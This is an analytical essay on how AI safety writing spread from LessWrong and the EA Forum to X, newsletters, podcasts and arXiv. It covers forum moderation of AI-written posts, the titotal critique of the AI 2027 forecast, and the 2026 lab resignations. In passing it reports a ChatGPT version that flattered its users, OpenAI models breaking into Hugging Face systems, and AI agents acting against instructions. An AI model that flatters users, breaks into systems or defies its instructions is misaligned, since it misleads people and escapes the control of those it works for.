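Employers and readers can now find writers who have no forum karma, as Dean Ball's career shows. X accounts that highlight machine-learning papers often post them before a forum can influence which ones they choose.

Established authors can also leave the forum more easily. In 2026, Neel Nanda objected to a LessWrong rule that seemed to require him to label several of his popular posts as AI-written. He said he would have either broken the rule or published the posts on a personal blog, perhaps with a link from LessWrong. His readers would probably have followed him there, but an unknown author has no existing audience to bring along.

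Much of the work that people publish elsewhere still ends up on the forums, where votes now give authors with mailing lists a second way to find readers. When Zvi Mowshowitz copies a newsletter post to LessWrong, readers vote on it as they would on anything else. A high score can bring it to people who don't subscribe, but he depends little on the score because his subscribers have already received the post.

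People who fund AI safety also pay attention to the forums. Lightcone Infrastructure quotes Eli Rose, who worked on Open Philanthropy's surveys and on several of its grants to Lightcone. Rose called LessWrong and the Alignment Forum the main place on the public internet for detailed discussion of safety research agendas, and increasingly saw links to them in mainstream news articles. Rose didn't feel attached to LessWrong, which makes the praise more convincing. But the quote doesn't show that grantmakers choose people by their karma, since a grantmaker may follow a link to a post that few people upvoted.

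Lightcone also said in a fundraising appeal that it believes LessWrong's ideas have clearly influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI developers. Even if it is right, those leaders could have learned the ideas years ago, so this is weak evidence about how much votes on new posts matter.

Chatbots also send new visitors to LessWrong. When one user asked several chatbots where to publish a report of an AI that had supposedly woken up, they all recommended the site. Many of these visitors presumably have no account. When LessWrong introduced recommendations for logged-in users, everyone else still saw posts sorted by karma and age, so votes would have had the most influence over what these newcomers saw.

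The effect of the extra venues depends on whether they choose work independently. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a forum notices 10 percent of good work, and that X, a podcast and a newsletter each notice 5 percent. If all four choose independently, the chance that at least one of them notices a given piece is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.23

If the three newer channels only repeat what the forum has already upvoted, the chance stays at 10 percent.

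| What the three newer channels do | Chance that somebody notices |
|---|---|
| All three copy the forum | 10% |
| One chooses independently | about 15% |
| Two choose independently | about 19% |
| All three choose independently | about 23% |

If three newer channels picked work independently of the forum, about 14 percent of good work would get noticed through them, more than through the forum alone. Losing a vote on LessWrong would then matter much less than it did in 2018. If the newer channels mostly repeat the forum's choices, they bring a bigger audience to work that already did well there and don't help anyone else.

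An experiment on a language model is probably closer to the bottom of the table, because arXiv readers, X accounts and company researchers can all find it without visiting a forum. A conceptual essay by an unknown author is probably closer to the top. arXiv may refuse to host it, which would leave accounts that share new preprints with nothing to post, and a podcast host is unlikely to invite someone they have never heard of. Forum votes therefore still matter most for conceptual writing, which the forums have always specialised in.

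### Why LessWrong rejects more newcomers

LessWrong's moderators review every new user's first post or comment before anyone can vote on it, and may reject it. They put rejected work in a public section of the site, where anyone can check their decisions.

In 2025, many new users submitted chatbot-written accounts claiming that an AI had become conscious. One moderator counted an average of about eight a day, up from less than one in the past. That count left out about 80 comments from the previous month, and a colleague's estimate was higher. Lightcone linked a jump in rejections that March to a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. The team redesigned its moderation tools and added automatic detection of AI-written text, cutting the time it spent on the queue by about 40 percent.

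By 2026, the submissions were harder to judge. Fewer people announced that their chatbot had awakened, and more described months of experiments they had run with its help. These posts used the right technical words but often didn't explain why the results mattered. Their authors often admitted they weren't experts and seemed to have made an honest effort. The moderators couldn't agree on whether the work in a couple of the posts was real.

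This is a particular problem for beginners. One user pointed out that LessWrong had always accepted imperfect posts from students, who learn from the feedback. Once AI-written posts are as good as students' posts, moderators can't exclude them by quality alone without excluding students too. The user suggested a separate channel for student work.

LessWrong used to ask people who used AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and to avoid typical chatbot style. Moderators enforced this fairly consistently against new users but very inconsistently against established ones. In 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* announced that software would also reject established users' posts if they looked too much like AI writing, and that the team would lower the threshold. Authors may still include text that a model wrote or substantially revised if they put it in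 a labelled block. They may use AI for research and light editing without a label.

According to the announcement, readers want to know what the author believes. If someone asks an author why they are so confident of a claim, it is a poor answer to say that a chatbot wrote the sentence and they aren't actually confident of it.

Nanda said he often dictated a full draft, had Gemini tidy it in his own style, and edited the result. He suggested letting authors declare that they stood by every word. A moderator replied that people, including some with high karma, were surprisingly bad at judging this about their own work. But the moderators also told him that dictation was fine and that the detector had found nothing wrong with the four posts he was worried about.

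Nanda could settle the matter in public with several moderators because they knew his work. Any author can message the team before publishing to ask for an exception, but a newcomer may not know that, and their first contact with the site may be a rejection. One new member read through the rejected posts to learn the rules and, in *A letter to the editor*, expressed surprise at how many of them the moderators had rejected as AI-written.

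Another critic thought the rule would drive away people who use AI to do alignment research, because even if their work was good, they would have to persuade people to read it despite a label that many associate with rubbish. A moderator answered that researchers could avoid the label by writing up the results themselves. In early 2026, the moderator also doubted that models could yet do useful alignment research without an expert, and expected the first such work to come from the big labs. The second argument becomes weaker as models improve, because outsiders using AI would then produce good research more often.

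The EA Forum has been more lenient. It asks authors to disclose AI writing in a line of text instead of putting it in a separate block. But Sarah Cheng left convinced that the forum should copy LessWrong's system for rejecting posts, even if fewer people posted in the short term.

### Who decides elsewhere?

Authors who publish outside the forums face other gatekeepers. Some explain their decisions better than LessWrong's voters do, while others give no explanation.

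| Gatekeeper | Who decides | Is the rule public? | Can an author appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum votes | Readers, weighted by karma | Yes, but voters needn't give reasons | Only against abuse |
| LessWrong's review of newcomers | Moderators, with AI detection | Mostly, and so are the rejected posts | By messaging the team |
| Alignment Forum | Staff choose members, who promote posts | Only in outline | By asking staff to promote a post |
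| X's For You feed | Software trained on users' behaviour | Partly | No, not against a post's ranking |
| Curators on X | The person who runs the account | Usually not | No formal way |
| Podcast hosts | The host | Sometimes | No formal way |
| Newsletter editors | The writer or editor | Usually not | No formal way |
| arXiv | Endorsers and volunteer moderators | Yes, though moderators use judgement | Yes, with limits |
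| Lab blogs | The employer | Usually not | Only inside the company |

X has released the code for its feed, but authors still can't use it to predict who will see a post. LessWrong's ranking formula is much simpler, so anybody can work out how far ten more points would move a post, though not why readers didn't give it those points.

arXiv has the clearest formal appeals process of the outside gatekeepers. Podcast hosts and newsletter editors don't owe an author an explanation, but an author they turn down can approach another host or start a newsletter the same day. Researchers at a company have fewer options, because their employer may be able to stop them from publishing the work anywhere.

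## Are claims checked as well outside the forums?

An author rejected by one venue can often publish elsewhere the same day, but readers still need someone to find the mistakes. On a forum, critics can point out mistakes directly under the post, where later readers will see the corrections. Most other venues make it harder to reply or to find replies later.

| Venue | Can critics reply on the same page? | Do good replies rise? | Does the author see them? | Can readers find the exchange a year later? |
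|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong and the EA Forum | Yes | Yes, by karma | Usually | Yes |
| Substack | If the author allows it | Partly, by likes | Usually | Yes, but not in the emailed copy |
| X | Usually | Software decides | Not always, on a busy account | With difficulty |
| arXiv | No | No | Only if someone tells them | Only through the critic's own paper |
| Lab blogs | Often not | No | Only if someone tells them | Rarely |
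| Podcasts | The host can object on air | No | The guest hears the host | If there is a transcript |

No venue forces authors to answer critics, but forum readers can easily see when an author hasn't answered a popular objection. X has Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections to other people's posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. This works better for correcting a fake quotation than for challenging a questionable assumption in a forecast. On arXiv, authors can replace a paper with a corrected version, but critics can't attach responses to it.

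### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* forecast

A dispute about *AI 2027* passed through most of these venues. The AI Futures Project released the scenario in April 2025 with a forecast and its code, and offered to pay people who found mistakes. The forecast estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, argued that the forecast's model had little support from evidence or theory.

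The simpler of the forecast's two methods extended a trend found by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, where length means how long a person would take. The forecast began with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent reliability and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. It put a probability of roughly 40 to 45 percent on a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to a finite total:

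4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The AI's time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 nanoseconds or 15 minutes, because the starting horizon doesn't appear in the sum. A Reddit user had already tried 15 nanoseconds in the full model, which also allows for slower trends, and still got a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder.

titotal also showed that METR's 11 data points couldn't determine the shape of the curve. Two different curves fitted them about equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

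The project's full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), argues that a system better than people at every task would have an infinite horizon, because the scale measures tasks by how long they take people. If AI can reach that point, the trend must at some stage grow faster than exponentially. The reply also says that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lengthen the first doubling time, because a weaker AI would be at an earlier, slower part of the curve.

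This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, which changed one input and left a closely related one alone. It doesn't show that each doubling should take 10 percent less time, rather than 5 or 20 percent. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had already conceded that the choice of function was "fairly arbitrary". The forecasters admitted their thinking on this point had been underdeveloped, but they now wanted to give the superexponential trend more than 45 percent.

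titotal was clearly right about another problem. The model assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, from 1.1 times the unaided speed at the start to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrived. When titotal ran the formula backwards to 2022, it gave about 0.6, as if researchers with AI tools had worked more slowly than researchers without them. This came from a bug. The code took the average of the whole multipliers, when Lifland had meant it to use only the part above 1. Halfway through the forecast, the two calculations give very different results:

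- as coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06
- as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

Fixing the bug delayed the median date by about nine months. That fix and other corrections, most of them prompted by titotal and another reader, Peter Johnson, moved the median under Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent.

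The AI Futures Project then replaced the model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it predicted a smaller speedup in research from AI before that point. The bug had exaggerated this speedup.

None of this proves that the scenario was wrong. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving about 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. A forecast can be fairly accurate even if the code supporting it has a serious mistake, so critics can improve the reasoning without settling who will be right.

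### What happened on which site

| Date | Step | Where |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The project releases its forecast and code | Its own website |
| Spring 2025 | Two of the scenario's authors share a related graph | A newsletter and X |
| By June 2025 | titotal questions the authors, and Lifland checks a draft | Private correspondence |
| 19 June 2025 | titotal publishes the critique | Substack, the EA Forum and LessWrong |
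| Soon afterwards | The authors concede some mistakes and award titotal $500 | Comments on the same three sites |
| December 2025 | The project publishes its full reply | Its Substack and LessWrong |
| December 2025 | The project releases a new model | Its blog and a new website |
| August 2026 | Lifland looks back on the dispute | The podcast AXRP |

In the LessWrong comments on *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, one reader complained that the forecasters seemed to have adjusted AI 2027's technical details to match their intuitions, and that the publicity had hidden this. Lifland agreed that people could get the wrong impression and said he might add a disclaimer. He hesitated because readers from outside the community might then dismiss a forecast that he considered informative.

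titotal's work got checked too. The critique originally accused the authors of leaving an important number out of their write-up, but the number was in a table in another section. titotal corrected the passage and apologised for having called it a falsehood.

Crossposting gave the critique three audiences but created three discussions. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo had to answer in more than one place, and titotal left the same response on LessWrong and Substack. When a post has several copies, a correction to one may never reach the readers of another. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, a review of titotal's post, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. One of the scenario's authors corrected Mowshowitz in the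 comments on the LessWrong copy, but the Substack text still contains the claim.

People who see a claim only on X can easily miss a correction made on a forum. A graph of a rising curve appeared in Scott Alexander's newsletter and on Kokotajlo's X account, and Alexander called it *AI 2027*'s prediction. titotal found that *AI 2027*'s model hadn't produced the curve. Lifland checked it against actual runs of the model and agreed that it was unrepresentative. *AI 2027*'s authors apologised in a LessWrong comment.

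Labels don't always prevent mistakes either. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that journalists had attributed his numbers to Kokotajlo, although a note beside the graphs labeled them as his. Lifland thought it better to display Kokotajlo's numbers, since Kokotajlo is more prominent. The host, Daniel Filan, had read titotal's critique and the reply before the interview, so he could ask about the disagreement without having Lifland explain it first.

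Lifland also said in the interview that Peter Johnson had found problems with the model before titotal did, but hadn't written a long post about them. Both critics' work improved the forecast, and the project paid both of them $500. But Johnson's work gave readers no article to share, and most people who know about the dispute know it through titotal's post, which received 286 karma on the EA Forum.

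### How often do mistakes get fixed?

This case shows that crossposting can bring a technical objection to the people able to fix the problem. It can't show how often that happens, because the critique became well known partly for succeeding. A similar mistake in a less famous forecast might have gone unnoticed. The authors were also unusually easy to correct because they released their code, paid their critics and took part in the same forums.

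Even with the code, few readers will do this much work. One reader, writing in *The practical value of flawed models*, a newsletter post copied to the EA Forum, had run the simulation and distrusted the superexponential curve enough to set its probability to roughly zero, but still missed many of the problems that titotal found in weeks of spare-time work. By the time titotal published the critique, the scenario had been online for more than two months and had reached a very large audience. Another commenter proposed that an independent editor recruit anonymous reviewers for such forecasts, because a critique was unlikely to reach as many people as the original.

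Neither this dispute nor the arguments about moderation below give a correction rate for any venue. Simple counts of notes, revisions or edits wouldn't give one either. A count of Community Notes on X misses false posts that never received a note. A new arXiv version may fix a serious error or just add an experiment, and authors often edit forum posts to fix spelling.

To compare venues fairly, researchers could collect 100 claims about AI safety that their authors later withdrew, then record where each first appeared and how long a correction took to appear on the same page. This would miss mistakes that authors never admitted, so specialists would also need to check a random sample of posts and papers.

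### When criticism drives authors away

A forum can attract many comments and still be bad at checking claims. Sarah Cheng found that drama produced the EA Forum's busiest and worst discussions. In January 2025, *What are we doing about the EA Forum?* described the site's moderation as very hands-off. When Cheng left in 2026, she had less confidence in that approach and did not trust the community to correct itself.

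LessWrong's moderators spent years on a dispute about one critic, Said Achmiz. In August 2025, Oliver Habryka banned him for three years. Habryka wrote in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year trying to change how Achmiz commented.

Achmiz often asked authors for a definition or an example, and he kept objecting if their answers didn't satisfy him. Under an essay about how to explain yeast, for instance, he disputed a claim that the explanation would let readers make cider from apples. He pointed to instructions according to which simple methods gave poor results.

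Habryka mainly objected that this kind of criticism takes much less effort to write than to answer. He guessed that a satisfactory reply takes about five times as long to write as the critical comment. At that rate, ten questions that take the critic 20 minutes to write would take the author 100 minutes to answer. Achmiz believed that authors had a duty to answer such questions and that readers should regard those who didn't as ignorant. The moderators rejected this rule, but most authors didn't know that, so they felt they had to reply.

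Habryka also suspected that votes became less reliable deep in these threads. He thought that by about the third level of replies, almost everyone still voting was a moderator or one of a few very active users with strong votes. If so, karma is least reliable in long technical arguments, where outside readers most need help judging who is right. But his account was partly a guess, because LessWrong's administrators look at individual votes only when they investigate abuse.

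*Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026), by a LessWrong author with more than 100 posts, argues that a forum can make people improve their arguments only if commenters are free to point out the flaws. The author says Habryka treated the comments about cider as insinuations without asking whether Achmiz was right. The author also describes emailing Achmiz about a confusing passage and eventually cutting a favourite analogy from it, which made the new version less entertaining but clearer.

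The author thought a site-wide ban was unnecessary because writers could already block Achmiz from their own posts. But Habryka had written in the 2025 announcement that the team had tried this, and that Achmiz had then attacked the writers who used the tool. Achmiz denied calling for anyone to punish them. He suggested an ignore function, or separate sections with different standards of rigour.

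The two sides also disagreed about whether Achmiz had driven authors away. He said no such claim about a top author had proved true. Habryka then found a comment in which Duncan Sabien, a prominent LessWrong writer, said he had published an essay elsewhere specifically to keep Achmiz out of the discussion. Achmiz accepted that as one example. Raymond Arnold, another moderator, had earlier recalled complaints from seven established users. One said Achmiz was the reason they had left, and three or four said behaviour like his made them participate less.

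Sabien isn't a typical author, though. Arnold's *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads* listed both him and Achmiz among the users who attracted the most complaints. Lukas Gloor, another critic of Achmiz, found his questions off-putting but added a year later that he couldn't recall any recent examples. The evidence shows that LessWrong lost some writing because of Achmiz, but not whether that loss outweighed the value of the mistakes he caught.

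When LessWrong banned Achmiz, it published about 9,000 words of reasons, and readers could see his rebuttal in the comments. One user replied that the ban was "a critical step backwards for this site". A newsletter writer who disliked Achmiz's questions could have blocked him without telling anyone.

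## Who gains and who loses from the shift?

People who already have an audience and employees of the leading AI companies, whom strangers listen to because of their job titles, gain most from the newer venues. Newcomers without contacts probably gain least, because the forums have become harder for them to enter and few of the alternatives help unknown researchers.

Most of the evidence comes from individual cases. In autumn 2026, three people published similar warnings in different places within a month, which makes their cases useful to compare.

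### Coxon, Robinson and Bengio

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was resigning, saying that neither company was acting responsibly (Huamani, 2026, Associated Press). He had never spoken publicly about his fears of AI, and the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge called the announcement his "first-ever tweet". The post had more than 115 million views the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and more than 150 million by 10 September (Fortune, 2026).

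People better known than Coxon had said much the same to far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports 6.1 million views for the post in which Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher, explained his departure from OpenAI in May 2024. A post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, got about 1 million views in two days. Coxon's post had roughly 25 times as many views as Leike's and 150 times as many as Sharma's.

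Lichtenberg thinks timing explains much of the difference. By September, 64 percent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was a bad idea, so a lot of readers already distrusted the industry. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also points to an incident earlier that year, when OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

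Coxon also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, according to Interconnects. Lambert suspects that he told AI safety advocacy groups about his plan and asked them to spread the post, which Lambert considers normal practice. Daniel Kokotajlo's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan came out the same day, whether by coincidence or design. Even so, Lambert thinks nobody, including Coxon, expected the post to spread so widely.

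Early help can matter a great deal because of what economists call an information cascade. Suppose people decide one after another whether to share a warning, and each person's private opinion is right slightly more often than not. If the first two share it, a third person who privately doubts it is outnumbered two to one and reasonably shares it too. So does everyone afterwards, although their sharing adds no new evidence. If the first two had ignored the same warning, it might not have spread.

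Lichtenberg uses this idea to argue that Coxon's reach doesn't make his claim more credible than Sharma's. It also helps people who can arrange the first few shares, which an unknown person with no contacts can't do.

David Robinson's departure from OpenAI became public through the press. He had worked there for three and a half years and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Business Insider was the first to report his departure, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). On 3 October, The Atlantic published his essay and Reuters published *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). A week later, Simon (2026) interviewed him for the American public radio network NPR in *Ex-OpenAI safety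 lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote his appeal to lab staff exclusively for the newsletter Transformer. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) quotes Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among people who had accepted the race to build more powerful AI. The quotation comes from Time magazine, which covered Coxon the day after his post. Bengio had a direct interest in the staff's decision because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that needs researchers to build AI meant to be safe by design.

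| Statement | Where it first appeared | How it spread | Part played by the forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's resignation, 8 September | X, with a newspaper exclusive alongside | Colleagues' posts on X, the press, politicians | Users discussed it afterwards |
| Robinson's resignation, early October | Business Insider, then his own essay in The Atlantic | Reuters, TechCrunch, NPR | None known |
| Bengio's appeal, 8 October | Transformer | The newsletter's own readers | None known |

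The forums had a less direct influence. According to Lichtenberg, the claim that AI could cause human extinction circulated for years among researchers and on effective altruist forums before senior politicians repeated it. Some of the people who supported Coxon had learned their arguments in those circles, but the three statements could reach an audience without forum votes.

Coxon would probably have done badly on LessWrong. Moderators would have had to approve his first post, and they reserve the front page for posts that don't aim to persuade. A thread accusing two companies of gambling with people's lives might well have stayed on a personal blog.

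The three statements show who can be heard as a witness or a public figure, but none of them was a research finding. A new way to detect deception in a language model might have spread quite differently.

### People who already have an audience

An established writer can easily add another venue, because some of the old audience will follow. When Joe Carlsmith, who writes about the philosophy of AI risk, moved from Open Philanthropy to an AI lab, he published his explanation as a forum post and as a recording on his podcast. Kokotajlo went from LessWrong to his own website and then to Rogan's show, where he could talk to people who had never heard of LessWrong or his website.

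Bengio can choose almost any venue. On 23 September he spoke to the United Nations Security Council about AI agents that had acted against instructions, and he posted the text on his website as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. His Transformer essay got fewer than 100 likes on the newsletter's page at first, but he had addressed it to researchers he had trained and people who had learned from his work, and reaching a few of them might matter more to him than reaching a large general audience.

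Coxon is a counterexample. He had no following, yet he reached a far larger audience on X than Leike did. An author can therefore have one enormous success without an existing audience. An existing audience is more useful for getting people to read the next piece, after the news has moved on.

### Employees of large labs

Strangers take a job at OpenAI or Anthropic as a sign that somebody has inside knowledge of the technology. Fortune introduced Coxon as "An Anthropic engineer" before giving his name. A person with the same opinions but no such job would have had trouble getting an exclusive in the Wall Street Journal.

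Working at Anthropic also brought three of Coxon's colleagues to the attention of business press readers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, backed him on X and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, both safety researchers at the company, also supported his account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

A researcher's standing can outlast the job. In January 2025 Steven Adler announced on X that he had left OpenAI after four years and called the race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble", according to Fortune (2025). A year and a half later, a trade journalist quoted his reply to Mark Zuckerberg.

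Leaving can also make a critic more believable. Coxon told Axios that he had quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from making the company sound powerful. This is a good answer to the suspicion that warnings of superhuman AI are marketing, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

Most lab employees never become known this way. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them, including co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development, but few people outside the companies could name ten signatories besides the co-founders. Speaking out is also risky. OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers over an alleged leak, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Bot Mutiny. Some people don't want the attention. After his resignation letter, Sharma planned to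 become "invisible" and study poetry, according to Tech Brew (2026).

### Newsletter writers, policy writers and journalists

Researchers who write their own newsletters can keep their readers when they change jobs, while those who publish only on an employer's blog would have to find their readers again. Lambert wrote the newsletter *Interconnects* while working at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. When he left, he told readers in *Farewell Ai2* that he would keep working on open models and gave them his personal email address. In a mid-2026 update for the podcast version of *Interconnects*, he wrote about how the newsletter fitted into his change of career.

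Such writers also reach new audiences through other publications. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, carried an interview with Lambert that came from ChinaTalk, a podcast about China and technology. People who work on export controls could hear him there without knowing the forums exist.

Newsletters also gain from this arrangement. Transformer published an essay by one of the world's most famous AI scientists that a forum might have hosted ten years ago. But many full-time writers depend on a handful of funders, so their position is weaker than a large readership suggests.

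Policy writers have done well because officials and their advisers respond to the press. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. A specialist can reach officials the same way with far fewer readers, as Dean Ball did when he went from a newsletter to the White House.

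Journalists decide which of these statements become news, and they tend to prefer a departure or a quarrel to a technical result. In February 2026, OpenAI research scientist Zoë Hitzig used a New York Times opinion piece to announce that she had resigned over advertising in ChatGPT. Editors chose her essay and Robinson's, and neither writer needed forum karma to be published. This puts researchers with a better argument but no resignation to announce at a disadvantage.

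Reporters still use the forums too. The freelance journalist who writes the Obsolete Newsletter covered Miles Brundage's resignation from OpenAI and the break-up of Brundage's team, then posted the full text on the EA Forum as well. The article reached the forum's readers as well as his subscribers, and people with inside knowledge could correct it in the comments.

### Academics and people who do slow work

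Academics should gain as more of the field's work appears in preprints and at conferences, because university hiring committees give credit for papers but not for forum karma. Academics who once had to learn a forum's customs to meet safety researchers can now often reach them by publishing papers as they normally would.

Bengio is already famous in the rest of AI research, so governments don't need to know how forum users rate him. He wrote in October that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, about 100 times what Lightcone needed for a year of running LessWrong and its other projects.

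Most academics are less well known than Bengio, however, and the large X accounts that share preprints favor papers from some countries and institutions over others. Since arXiv tightened its rule on position papers, an early-career academic with a conceptual argument may find LessWrong the quickest place to publish it, even though the post won't help with a job application.

Researchers who work slowly or whose conclusions need several qualifications are at a disadvantage when a feed drops posts after 48 hours. Lambert thinks Coxon's warning spread partly because "fear sells" and fear is the simplest story to tell. Robinson argues that OpenAI looks for problems after a release and then improves its safeguards, so some failures will always come first, and that those failures get larger as the systems become more capable. This argument takes more steps than Coxon's main claim, which fits into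 a sentence, so it suits a magazine essay better than a post.

Lambert is himself an example of the problem. He thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes cyberattacks on vital infrastructure and the misuse of biology seriously. After Coxon's post, he complained that there was only "a very narrow path" left for this view, because people who want faster AI development would dismiss all safety concerns along with the most extreme ones. His readers disagreed, and one argued in the comments that the Hugging Face break-in already showed a substantial risk of losing control of AI.

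The policy commentator Anton Leicht worries about a similar loss, according to Transformer. He thinks a badly run popular campaign could ruin the field's strongest assets, which are its expert credibility and the public's mild support for regulation.

Difficult work still has outlets. Daniel Filan will spend two hours on a single research agenda, and people who follow the field closely still read long posts. Some insiders think the field has given abstract arguments too much attention. When 17 prominent safety experts were asked in a survey two years earlier about the community's mistakes, their main complaints were that it was too insular and relied on overly theoretical arguments. On that view, researchers benefit from having to explain their work to a wider audience.

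### Are the newer venues more open to newcomers?

Anyone can open an X account or start a newsletter without a moderator's approval, but publishing is only useful if somebody reads the result. Most people who became known through the newer venues brought something valuable with them.

| Person | Where they became known | What they already had | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | Newsletter | A decade around think tanks | A White House job |
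| Jacob Coxon | One thread on X | Research jobs at two leading labs | Worldwide press coverage |
| John Sherman | Podcasts and video | Decades in television and video production | A short-lived job at a safety organisation |

Sherman comes closest to being an outsider. He says he knew nothing about AI until he read Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time, which predicted that everyone on Earth would die if somebody built a sufficiently powerful AI. He started explaining the risk to ordinary people, and the Center for AI Safety hired him as its director of public engagement.

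A little over two weeks later, the Center parted ways with Sherman after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want the companies shut down. He now runs GuardRail Now, a non-profit that talks to the public about AI risk, and is president of the AI Risk Network. The newer venues let him enter the field without a technical background and stay in it after an established organisation dropped him, but they also preserved the remarks that lost him the job.

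People have built careers on the forums from less promising beginnings. Wei Dai became respected mainly by replying to other people. *AI 2027* corrected its model in response to criticism from titotal, who wrote under a pseudonym and had no employer's name to lend authority. Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong for years before most journalists had heard of him. It is harder to tell how much a preprint helped its author's career, because the author usually has a supervisor or employer who may have provided the same opportunities.

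All these examples leave out the people who tried and failed. Suppose 1,000 people start newsletters about AI safety and five get good jobs as a result, while 200 people write regularly on LessWrong and four get good jobs. The newsletters would produce more success stories, but a newcomer's chance would have been four times as high on LessWrong, at 2 percent compared with 0.5 percent.

Nobody has full figures on who gains and who loses from the shift. A fair comparison would take everyone who opened a newsletter, X account or forum account in a given month to write about AI safety, and check a few years later who had found work in the field. It would also need to record each person's starting position, because a former think-tank director has advantages that a self-taught student lacks.

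X is clearly more open than LessWrong to newcomers with a lab job or a good contact at a newspaper, but probably not to self-taught people with neither. X can test a small account's posts on strangers, but a couple of hundred views are much less useful than a reply from a researcher who understands the work. Forum comments used to provide such replies, and still can for people who get past the moderators.

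Some groups may remain underrepresented wherever they publish. Few women work in AI safety, particularly in technical roles, although a 2025 survey cited by Transformer found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India, told Transformer that AI safety can't produce a solution that benefits him if people like him have no voice in it. He now runs the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who want to make videos about AI safety. Such programmes can bring in people the forums never attracted, but their organisers decide whom to admit.

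### People who stay off X

People who never use X can still follow news as big as the three autumn statements. Robinson and Bengio published theirs elsewhere, and so many news organisations covered Coxon's thread that it was hard to miss.

Being on X matters more for everything below that level. Hubinger, Marks and Benton first supported Coxon on X, where anyone could ask them what they meant. People who relied on the press got a few quotations a day or two later. A researcher who isn't on X can't join an argument there while it is going on, or notice that a machine-learning professor has misread their paper.

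Staying away also has advantages. According to Interconnects, several groups in the AI world attacked Coxon personally after his post, using details from his account and his life. Some well-known researchers supported him, but a newcomer without such support might have found the same attention unbearable.

### Does paying for newsletters give funders more influence?

LessWrong had its busiest year in 2025 while losing much of its institutional funding. Lightcone Infrastructure says many of its former funders still thought its work was cost-effective but had stopped giving, or now gave much less, because of "political or institutional constraints on their giving".

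This is Lightcone's own account, from an appeal to donors, who might hesitate if they thought experts had lost confidence in the organisation. Eli Rose's praise for LessWrong, which Lightcone quotes in the same appeal, does fit its explanation, but the funders might describe their reasons differently.

Donations paid for these costs in 2025:

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven, its Berkeley campus, after rental income | $0.4 million |
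| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million |
| Mortgage interest postponed from 2024 | $1.0 million |
| **Total** | **$3.1 million** |

Lightcone had no postponed interest to pay in 2026, so it needed about $2 million and hoped to raise $3 million. If it got less than $1.4 million, it expected to close and sell the campus. It promised to find a good home for LessWrong's existing posts, but its head didn't expect to keep running the site on a much smaller budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that still supported Lightcone, offered to add 12.5 percent to the first $2.6 million of donations, or $325,000 at most. LessWrong was still running in late 2026.

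Voters and moderators decide whose work people read on a forum, so its funder has little say. Someone who funds a newsletter can choose an editor they trust, and a programme for video makers selects its presenters before they have an audience. If grantmakers move money from forums to newsletters and creators, they should gain influence over who gets heard.

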